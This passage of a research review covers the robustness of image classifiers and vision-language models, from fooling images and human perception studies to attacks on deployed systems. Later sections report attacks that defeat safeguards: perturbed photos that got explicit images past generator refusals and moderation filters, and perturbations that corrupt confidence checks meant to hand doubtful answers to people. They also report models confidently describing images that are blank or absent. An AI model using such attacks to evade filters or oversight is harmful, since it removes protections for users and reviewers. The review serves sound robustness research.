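The success rate is therefore about 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data, and about 13.4 points lower with ten times as many weights. But large models usually train on large datasets, so each formula captures some of the other variable's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, the figure for data shrank to 0.46 points, while the figure for model size fell only to 12.5. The paper's main figure for data thus mostly reflects model size. Even the joint figures are rough, because they come from only 36 models, which also differ in design and training method.

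This agrees with an experiment by Taori and colleagues, who cut the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same. Zimmerli and colleagues did not adjust for clean accuracy, so their scaling formulas can't show whether larger models resist these changes better than their clean accuracy would predict.

The content of the training images appears to matter more than their number. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the selection, which is plausible, but nobody trained the same model on selected and unselected images to check.

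### Right once, or right every time

Accuracy is an average over images, so it doesn't show whether a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in models that give answers in words to questions with or without a picture. Their test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Typical tasks are counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, or listing the colours of certain letters in a neon sign.

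Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

The family's consistency score is the product of this value over the four questions. If a model gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right, its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its consistency score is 5/15, or 33%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
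| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% for consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points for consistency, with refusals to answer accounting for 4.4 of the 29.4. Some widening is inevitable because a single wrong answer in sixteen tries fails the whole question. The models also differ in how they fail. GPT-6.2 Astra was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%. Nearly all its errors were therefore on questions it got wrong every time, so repeating the question and taking a vote would not help. Over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions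 a model always missed and half from answers that varied between tries.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A separate AI model sorted the errors by cause, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases. Questions with pictures made up 58% of the test, so perception errors could be expected to form a majority. The 73% also pools all the models, and the two weakest produced almost a third of the failures. Still, letting a model reason for longer helped much less on questions with pictures. On Gemini 4 Carbon, raising effort from low to high increased consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

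As with ImageNet-A, the selection of questions affects the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it at least once, so the error rates don't represent everyday use. The test isn't trivial for people either. Even after the researchers dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved, individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores. The researchers did not measure how consistent people are. However people compare, the models' drop from single-try accuracy to consistency matters to anyone who plans to run a model thousands of times unsupervised.

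### Images that accuracy leaves out

All these surveys measure accuracy, so an image with no correct label, such as static, doesn't affect a classifier's score. Doubling a network's logits would make it more confident about static without changing its accuracy. In the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues described earlier, gains in ImageNet accuracy beyond 76% did not improve the detection of unfamiliar images.

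For images that someone has searched for, Miller and colleagues give a mathematical reason not to trust the line. In their model, the images of two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, scatter around the points yμ with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. In the new images, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and σ becomes γσ. For a linear classifier whose weights θ also have length 1, the two accuracies are related by

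$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{original}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

If Δ is random, θ · Δ is typically about 1/√d in size, so the last term is small and all classifiers lie close to one line. With 3,072 dimensions, β = 2 and the other constants equal to 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy typically gets between 94.6% and 95.4% on the new images. But someone who knows the classifier's weights can point Δ directly against them, which makes θ · Δ equal to −1 and lowers accuracy to 36%. An equally accurate classifier with different weights may lose far less under the same Δ.

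Recht and colleagues used their new photographs to test the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy was almost exactly what the trend among ordinary networks predicts from its accuracy on the original test set. Under adversarial attack, the network labels 44% of test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks with similar accuracy on unaltered images get almost none right.

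## Comparisons with human observers

Nguyen and colleagues described some of their fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing this on people, so the claim was at first an assumption.

Psychologists have since asked people two questions about such images: which label did a network give, and what does the image show? The first is much easier, because someone choosing between "baseball" and "violin" for a pattern of red stitches on white will choose "baseball" without seeing a ball. Only answers to the second question can show whether an image is a fooling image.

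### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people in total, and 200 in most experiments. In seven of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the machine's labels.

Four experiments used the same 48 CPPN images, which Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. In the first, people saw each image with AlexNet's label and a random label from the other 47 images. The second replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob that AlexNet had labelled "bagel". The third showed all 48 labels at once. In the fourth, people again saw all 48 labels but were asked only "What is this?", with no mention of a machine.

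The other four experiments used static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures. Most of the averages below come from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Images and choice | Chance | Average agreement with the network | People who agreed more often than chance |
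| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPPN images, network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| CPPN images, network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| CPPN images, 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| CPPN images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Static, one of eight images to match a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits, nine wrong digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
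| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Computer-drawn objects, two labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the last column and concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images. Even for the static, results were above chance for all eight images. They note that these images often contain a small object near the centre, visible on very close inspection.

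### How much agreement is that?

Dujmović and colleagues object that the last column counts everyone who agreed with the network, however slightly. Someone who picks one of 48 labels at random for each of 48 images will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, 45% of people choosing at random would count as agreeing with it, since 26.4% would get two or more matches and 37.2% would get exactly one.

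The real figure of 88% is far above 45%, so the agreement isn't just luck. But it is weak, since none of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched AlexNet on even half of the images.

A simple correction for guessing also suggests that people rarely knew the answer. Suppose people know the network's label for a share k of the images and guess at random on the rest. With n labels to choose from, they agree with the network on a share

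$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

of the images. The 74.2% in the first experiment then gives k = 48%, but the 10.1% in the third gives only 8%, for the same images. If people had simply known the labels, k should have stayed about the same. It looks more as though they were ruling out labels that didn't fit the colours or shapes, which works well against one random alternative and poorly against 47.

Agreement also varied greatly between images. With 48 labels to choose from, people agreed with the network at or below chance level on 21 of the 48 images, and their most popular answer differed from the network's on about three quarters of all the images. One image, labelled "chainlink fence", looked so much like a chain-link fence that Dujmović and colleagues doubt anyone would call it uninterpretable.

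They then ran five experiments of their own, with 200 people in each. For the first, they took ten of the CPPN images and chose other labels that also fitted the visible features. For example, they showed a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano" with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had chosen its label with more than 99% confidence, even though it was choosing from all 1,000 labels.

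Agreement between people and the network also fell, from well above chance to below it, when people saw the least convincing of five fooling images for each class instead of the most convincing. The network was equally confident about both sets.

The choice of alternatives makes some of these results less impressive than they look. In the last experiment, at least nine of ten networks gave each image the same label, yet people chose that label less often than chance. But the researchers had based the alternatives on what other people said they saw in the images, so a preference for them was to be expected. They had also removed any images that did look like the class.

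The experiment with new static images avoids this problem. Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and adjusted them by gradient steps until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a chosen class more than 99% confidence. People saw a class name, five real photographs of that class and three of the static images, and had to pick the static image that matched the class. They did no better than chance overall, and not significantly better on any single image. People also performed at chance on the static images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for MNIST digits.

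### What a fooling image has to fail

Anyone who saw a robin in an image of static could also guess that a network had labelled it "robin". If people guess the network's labels no better than chance, that is therefore good evidence that they don't see the objects. Better guesses are only weak evidence that they do, because a matching colour can be enough to guess the label. The gradient-made static is unrecognisable whether the test is seeing the object or guessing the label, while some of the CPPN images are recognisable and others are not.

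Zhou and Firestone largely accept this distinction. They think it unlikely that their subjects truly recognised most of the images, and they separate looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A snakeskin shoe looks like a snake but doesn't look to be one. They add that a network's output can't reflect this difference, because the network has to pick a label from its list.

That excuses the network's label but not its confidence, because the network could have divided its probability among several labels, as people divided their answers. Zhou and Firestone suggest that applying softmax to people's votes could also produce high confidence. For most of the CPPN images, though, that confidence would be in a different label from the network's.

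A direct test would show people an image without labels, ask what it is, and accept "nothing" as an answer. Neither paper reports results from such a test. Even the people asked "What is this?" had to choose one of the 48 labels.

### Small changes that sway people

People are assumed to go on seeing the original object in an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether this holds when people get only a glimpse of the image. They altered photographs of cats to make ten networks label them as dogs, and vice versa. They did the same with spiders and snakes, and with broccoli and cabbage. Each network had an extra first layer that imitated how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people could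 notice.

The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, and pressed one of two buttons. As a control, the researchers turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, which distorts the picture just as much but hardly affects networks. Some people took part with more than one pair of classes, which gave 91 comparisons. In 61 of these, the person was less accurate with the attack than with the control.

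The researchers ran a second test to see whether the changes pushed people towards a particular class or merely spoiled the picture. They altered an image of, for example, an airplane towards the class "dog" and asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. Neither answer was right, but people chose the attack's target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes.

The effect was modest, an increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points over the control, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). That paper's first experiment has exactly the same numbers of participants as the 2018 study, so it probably reports the same data rather than a replication. The ten networks used to make the images got none of them right.

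Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people with unlimited time aren't fooled, but they tested this only informally. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs in altered images, and the error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control. Veerabadran's team acknowledges that changes this large may have hidden important parts of the images.

Their main experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, the researchers altered one version of a photograph of an omelette towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck. With changes of just 2 steps, they picked the version that the attack predicted on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the images did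 so on 85.3%.

Two extra choices in a hundred is a tiny effect, but with this many people it is statistically reliable. It could occur without anyone seeing a cat in the omelette. The result fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial changes carry real information about the target class, since people who had nothing else to go on used a little of it. In a further experiment, people found changes made with transformers more convincing than those made with convolutional networks, perhaps because the transformers' changes followed edges more closely.

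These photographs were at least 256 pixels wide. Bartoldson and colleagues had people relabel attacked images from CIFAR-10, which are much smaller, and found that attacks with a budget of 8 steps sometimes changed what people saw.

### Images that match a photograph inside the network

Vision scientists use the word metamers for stimuli that differ physically but look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, constructed the equivalent for networks. If f_k(x) is the list of numbers that a network's k-th stage computes for a photograph x, a model metamer is another image x′ for which

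$$f_k(x') \approx f_k(x)$$

To make each image, they started from white noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to bring its numbers at stage k closer to the photograph's. They kept the image only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of images and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Every later stage depends only on the numbers from stage k, so those stages match too, and the network's confidence is roughly the same as for the photograph.

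A metamer from an early stage usually looks like the original photograph, because the network has discarded little information by then. Later stages discard more, so their metamers can look very different. If a network discarded the same information that people do, people would still recognize the same kind of object in its metamers.

About 20 people took part in each experiment. They briefly saw a metamer or a normal photograph and then clicked on one of 16 pictured categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For all ten standard networks in the main tests, people's recognition of the metamers fell with each successive network stage and was close to chance at the last stages. Their wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, which suggests that they saw no hint of a class in the images.

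This is stronger evidence that people can't recognise such images than the label-guessing studies provide. People named what they saw instead of predicting a machine's answer, and nobody picked the alternatives to mislead them. The search also aimed only to reproduce what the network computes for an ordinary photograph, not to produce high confidence, and the result usually looked like noise. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did networks trained on restyled pictures to rely less on texture.

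In all five image networks that Feather and colleagues first tested, adversarial training made metamers clearly more recognisable to people, but training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised the late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs. They also chose from only 16 categories, which makes their scores look better than free naming would.

More robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31, which could be chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One had filters to prevent distortion when the network shrinks its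 internal image, and the other began with a model of the primate visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much better. Adversarial training evidently makes metamers more recognisable through something that robustness scores don't measure.

Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too, and those they did recognise tended to be the ones people could name. Many of the image changes that don't affect a late stage are therefore specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that matching several convolutional networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable images even for late stages. In the experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, however, agreement among ten networks didn't make fooling images any easier for people to interpret. The two results are compatible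 because networks can agree on a label for different internal reasons, and matching their internal activations is a much stricter requirement than matching their labels.

Borji altered photographs until they looked like coloured noise, but the network still gave them their original labels. Borji notes that nobody has measured how people's ability to recognise such photographs declines as the changes grow.

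### Are human-like networks more robust?

If adversarial training makes networks somewhat more human-like, making them more human-like might make them robust. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Hoak, Li and McDaniel looked for such a link in 144 networks. They took each network's scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a set of tests that compare networks with brain recordings and human behaviour and measure accuracy on distorted images. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack.

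The average scores accounted for very little of the variation in robust accuracy. At the smallest budget, similarity to human behaviour accounted for 5.7% of it and similarity to brain recordings for 9.4%. At the largest budget, the figures were 0.0% and 2.9%. The largest budget was only 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, because the researchers wanted a wide spread of scores.

Some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness, especially those measuring responses to texture or a preference for shape over texture. Hoak and colleagues suggest that training networks to score well on these benchmarks could improve robustness. That is worth trying, but the evidence is thin. They calculated 315 correlations, one for each benchmark at each budget, and about 16 of those would pass the usual 5% test by luck alone. The correlations also can't show which property causes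 the other. The survey excluded seven networks with a built-in model of the visual cortex because AutoAttack didn't work properly on them, so it didn't test one of the more obvious ways to make a network brain-like.

In the 2025 workshop paper *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues measured which parts of a picture adversarial attacks change. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, attacks had to make larger changes to alter their labels, but those changes fell less and less on the parts that people use to recognise the object. Adversarial training made the necessary changes larger and shifted them towards the parts people use. Harmonisation, which trains a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, had both effects without the loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes.

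*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposes a harder test, in which people label images that two networks classify differently. People can't agree with both networks, so their answer counts against at least one. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network over an ordinary one. When both networks were adversarially trained, the images were often unrecognisable.

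Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to avoid that difficulty. They searched for generator inputs that produced pictures one robust ImageNet network would confidently label as, say, a lion and another as a race car. Because the generator had learned from photographs, all 1,008 pictures contained object-like shapes. Sixty people chose between the two labels, and ten judged each picture.

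Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The average over the four networks has to be about 50%, however human-like they are, because every human choice matches exactly one of the two networks being compared. The experiment could have found that one network matched people's choices much more often than the others, but it didn't.

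The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be hard, so the gap may well be smaller on ordinary photographs. The 17 networks' robust accuracies ranged from 39% to 61%, but Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust ones agreed more with people.

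## Tests of vision-language models in current use

Many people now give their images to vision-language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, instead of classifiers. An image encoder, often CLIP or a related model, turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A language model takes these vectors and the user's question as input and generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The answer can be any text, including "I can't tell" or "this is just noise".

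Letting a model decline to label an image removes one cause of confident errors, because a classifier with a fixed list of labels has none for an image that shows no object. The labels given to many unrecognisable images also depend on the quirks of a single network. For example, CLIP was less accurate on photographs that Borji had altered to look like noise while another network still gave them their original labels.

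Vision-language models still use softmax to choose every token, and their image encoders are the same kind of network that was fooled by images found in earlier searches. Adding a language model also means that the system can go wrong in a new way, by answering from the question without using the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that deleting three quarters of the image vectors lowered two open models' scores by only about 3% on a test of which objects a picture contains.

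Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested vision-language models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. When they heavily blurred these pictures at the size the model receives, the share of answers that matched the picture fell by 20 to 48 percentage points. Blur and noise also made GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon less likely to give the answer that matched the picture. Models therefore tend to give the usual answer ("parrot") when a picture is unclear. The test on the open models only compared two answers, so it doesn't show how often those models would have declined to answer.

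### Blank and meaningless pictures

Few researchers have tested whether current models decline to answer when an image shows nothing recognizable. Nobody seems to have published a test of the newest closed models on pure static or evolved fooling images.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They took questions about real pictures, from chest X-rays to video frames, and replaced each picture with a black one, a wrong one from the same field or a wrong one from another field. Ten open models answered as if they had the right picture in 45% to 88% of cases. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did so for nearly three quarters of the black pictures. The true rates are probably lower, because an AI judge scored the answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of the failures it flagged.

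These failures differ somewhat from those in the fooling-image experiments, because the model can take the label from the question. One question, "Where is the colon most prominent from this view?", already implies that the picture shows a colon. Nguyen and colleagues gave their network only an image, so the label had to come from the pixels.

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, asked models more neutral questions about patches of a single colour. The models had to choose between human, animal, cartoon, alien and other, and the wording of the prompt could completely change their answers. Qwen2-VL-2B called all 400 patches human when the prompt described the categories as kinds of face, but none human when it gave only the category names. LLaVA-1.5 called none human when the categories were described as kinds of face, but called every patch human when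 the prompt suggested that there might be a face-like pattern. When asked to describe 20 of the patches, Qwen2-VL-2B described a person every time, which is about the closest these tests come to a fooling image. Both models are small and older, though.

Most of the evidence on closed models comes from tests in which the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and similar models about images that were never supplied. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions like those common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Four such models also kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks without the images.

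*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether images depicted anything, after an optimiser had made them on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to represent chosen concepts. GPT-5 recognised the intended concept in 40% to 50% of the animal images and about a quarter of those in weaker categories. A correct guess counted as a success, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether GPT-5 would decline to name a concept when shown a meaningless image.

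### Why training rewards an answer

Ahmed and colleagues trace the habit to the training loss. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the picture, and let H be the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The best model that ignores the picture has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

If the picture always settles a yes-or-no question, a model that uses it can reach a cross-entropy loss of zero. The lowest average loss a model can reach without the picture is 0.69 if the answer is "yes" half the time, but only 0.33 if it is "yes" nine times out of ten. When questions give away most of their answers, training therefore only weakly favors models that use the picture. And if the training data contain no blank or mismatched pictures, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to them. Likewise, an ordinary classifier's cross-entropy loss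 doesn't depend on how it responds to kinds of images missing from its training data.

The obvious fix is to add such pictures to the training data, paired with refusals to answer. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different mixtures of training data. The first three columns show the share of replaced pictures on which the model answered anyway, and the last shows the share of correct pictures on which it wrongly declined to answer.

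| Pictures used in the extra training | Black | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | Wrongly declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct and both wrong kinds | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

After training on black pictures, the model could detect black pictures but almost no others. The MNIST networks with a class for fooling images failed in a similar way. Training on all four kinds of picture worked far better, but the model then declined to answer on more than a fifth of the pictures where it should have answered. After training to decline unanswerable text questions shown with the correct picture, the model still answered on 77% of the replaced pictures.

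### When the models do decline

A prompt can also make a model decline to answer more often. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made exam questions unanswerable by masking, cropping or darkening the picture, or by rewriting the question. With a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of these questions and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. When the prompt spelled out consequences for wrong answers, the rates rose to 41.7% and 37.2%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by one percentage point for Claude and by six or seven for GPT-5, a loss that seems small compared with the gain. Adding a second copy of Claude to check the first copy's answers raised Claude's rate to 82.9%, but its accuracy on answerable questions dropped from 60.7% to 38.2%.

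Standard tests of this ability don't cover static either. According to *Dr. No* (2026), UNK-VQA and MM-UPD create unanswerable questions by methods such as changing a noun, pairing a question with the wrong picture or removing the right option.

Newer models do somewhat better when a picture loses a detail they need. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) compared answers about whole photographs with answers about the same photographs cut into tiles, and picked out the questions that a model got right only with the tiles. When shown the whole photographs, two Claude and two Gemini models said they couldn't tell in 49% to 57% of these cases, and the rest of their answers were wrong. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 made up 5% and 9% of the cases for the Claude models but 43% and 48% for the Gemini models. The multiple-choice format, which always offers a plausible guess,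 may explain part of this, since the Gemini models were much less inclined to claim that they could read tiny printed codes.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) also finds that 19 models' stated confidence was largely uninformative, even though the best two were more accurate than the young adults.

Ordinary noise over a readable picture is now a minor problem. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), the heaviest grain lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for Claude Opus 5, the largest drop of any model, and by 0.1 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some older models could recognise that a picture was mostly noise. In an example from *Know What You do not Know* (2025), GPT-4V eventually reported multicoloured noise patterns, with 30% confidence. A Claude model in the same paper did worse with blur. It correctly placed a bridge in Kyoto at first,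 but then placed the blurred scene at Lake Como with 75% confidence.

### Attacks that carry over to production systems

Random grain does much less harm than an optimised change. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked production systems without access to their weights. They altered a photograph until several public CLIP models gave it nearly the same vector as a different picture or a phrase, then submitted it to the production system. In most tests, they changed no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. They chose a long-established attack to find the least that an attacker could achieve.

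In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing, towards the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether each photograph was real. In another, they altered photographs of each of ten public figures towards those of the other nine, which gave 90 pairings.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to name the person | Named the attacker's choice |
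| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |

(The first Gemini figure is for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview and the other two are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

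The middle column counts every answer that didn't name the right person as a success for the attacker. That would include "I don't know", so the last column is the better measure of confident error. Hiding an identity is easier than replacing it with a chosen one.

A third test used explicit photographs that three image generators had refused to redraw as cartoons. After Zhang and colleagues altered the photographs to resemble toys, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests. Two commercial filters also passed the altered photographs. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues had caused the opposite mistake by getting a commercial moderation service to flag harmless images as objectionable. Across the identity and explicit-image tests, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 22% to 100% on six models.

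The cartoons still showed the original explicit content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system's request check depends on the image's vector, which the attack had changed, and that the generator works from the visible picture.

Text in the picture makes these attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues needed changes of up to 32 steps to pass off an acne drug that causes birth defects as a prenatal supplement, because the models could read the box. Five of the six models then called the drug safe in pregnancy in all five tries, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. The attack failed on screenshots of news articles if it altered only the photograph, or if the question directed the model to the text. Zhang and colleagues concede that some of the changes are visible at high resolution.

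The researchers picked suitable pictures and targets by hand, so the percentages don't estimate how often an arbitrary attack would work. But a real attacker could also choose the pictures and test many versions before using one. Modern image encoders evidently have enough in common for image changes developed on public models to work on private ones.

### The same answer with a different confidence

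Many systems check the model's confidence before they accept an answer and pass doubtful cases to a person. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked this check by altering the picture. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 and rejected any that altered a single character of the model's answer. Within those limits, they lowered the model's confidence in correct answers and raised its confidence in wrong ones.

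This is possible because the answer depends only on which token is most likely at each step, so the model answers "Yes" whether that token has a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. But 62% of the effect remained when the researchers also kept all the token probabilities close to their original values, so most of it doesn't depend on large changes in probability that leave the answer the same.

The study tested four open models on three sets of questions, using seven measures of confidence. Some measures used token probabilities, and others used small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations. Before the attack, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 72% to 83% of pairs, taking the median of the seven measures for each model and question set. After the attack, this median was 9% or lower for every model and question set. The figure fell below the 50% expected from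 guessing in 83 of the 84 combinations of model, question set and measure.

That attack requires knowing which answers are correct. An attacker who does not know this can instead lower high confidence scores and raise low ones. This approach still pushed both measures it was tested on below 50%.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the result into two parts:

$$A_{\text{attacked}} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

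Each A is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, and w is the share of pairs whose two answers are the same text, such as a correct "yes" and a wrong "yes". In those pairs the wording can't help distinguish right from wrong, so the result depends on how far the attack can move each score. In the one combination that stayed above 50%, w was 0.525, and A was 0.567 for same-text pairs and 0.467 for the rest, which gives 0.520 overall. The attack was less effective there because the scores it could reach for correct and wrong answers rarely overlapped.

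Under attack, one check that normally accepted 10% of wrong answers let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2% on a test where half of all answers were wrong. Using a second, independent model as the check helped only until the attacker gained access to that model too.

These tests all require access to the models' weights, and the models were small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The main results also exclude confidence that a model states in words, which is often the only kind users of a closed system can see.

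### More time to reason

Current models can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This might help against attacks, since a model that reasons for longer could notice feathers in a picture it was about to label "seashore". *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites an early test by Zaremba and colleagues on o1-v, an older OpenAI reasoning model that accepts images. Attacked photographs fooled it 46% of the time, and the longest reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%.

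McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked image resembles the model's training data. If the encoder represents a bird as something else, the language model reasons about the wrong thing. In their example, an ordinary model described an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which received only that description, chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. An adversarially trained model described a black bird, possibly a duck. From this description, Claude chose "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more.

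The test compared three versions of LLaVA on 200 photographs, with and without a written chain of reasoning. The attacks had originally targeted other models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Adversarial training | Unaltered, no reasoning | Unaltered, reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
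| FARE | Light, image encoder only | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2 | Heavy, encoder and later training | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

The gains on attacked photographs were 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two as statistically significant, but the first two differ by just six photographs. The attacks had no effect on Delta2 to begin with, so reasoning added about as much as it does on any photograph. I think this table shows that a robust encoder preserves the normal benefit of reasoning, which is a weaker claim than saying that reasoning itself adds robustness.

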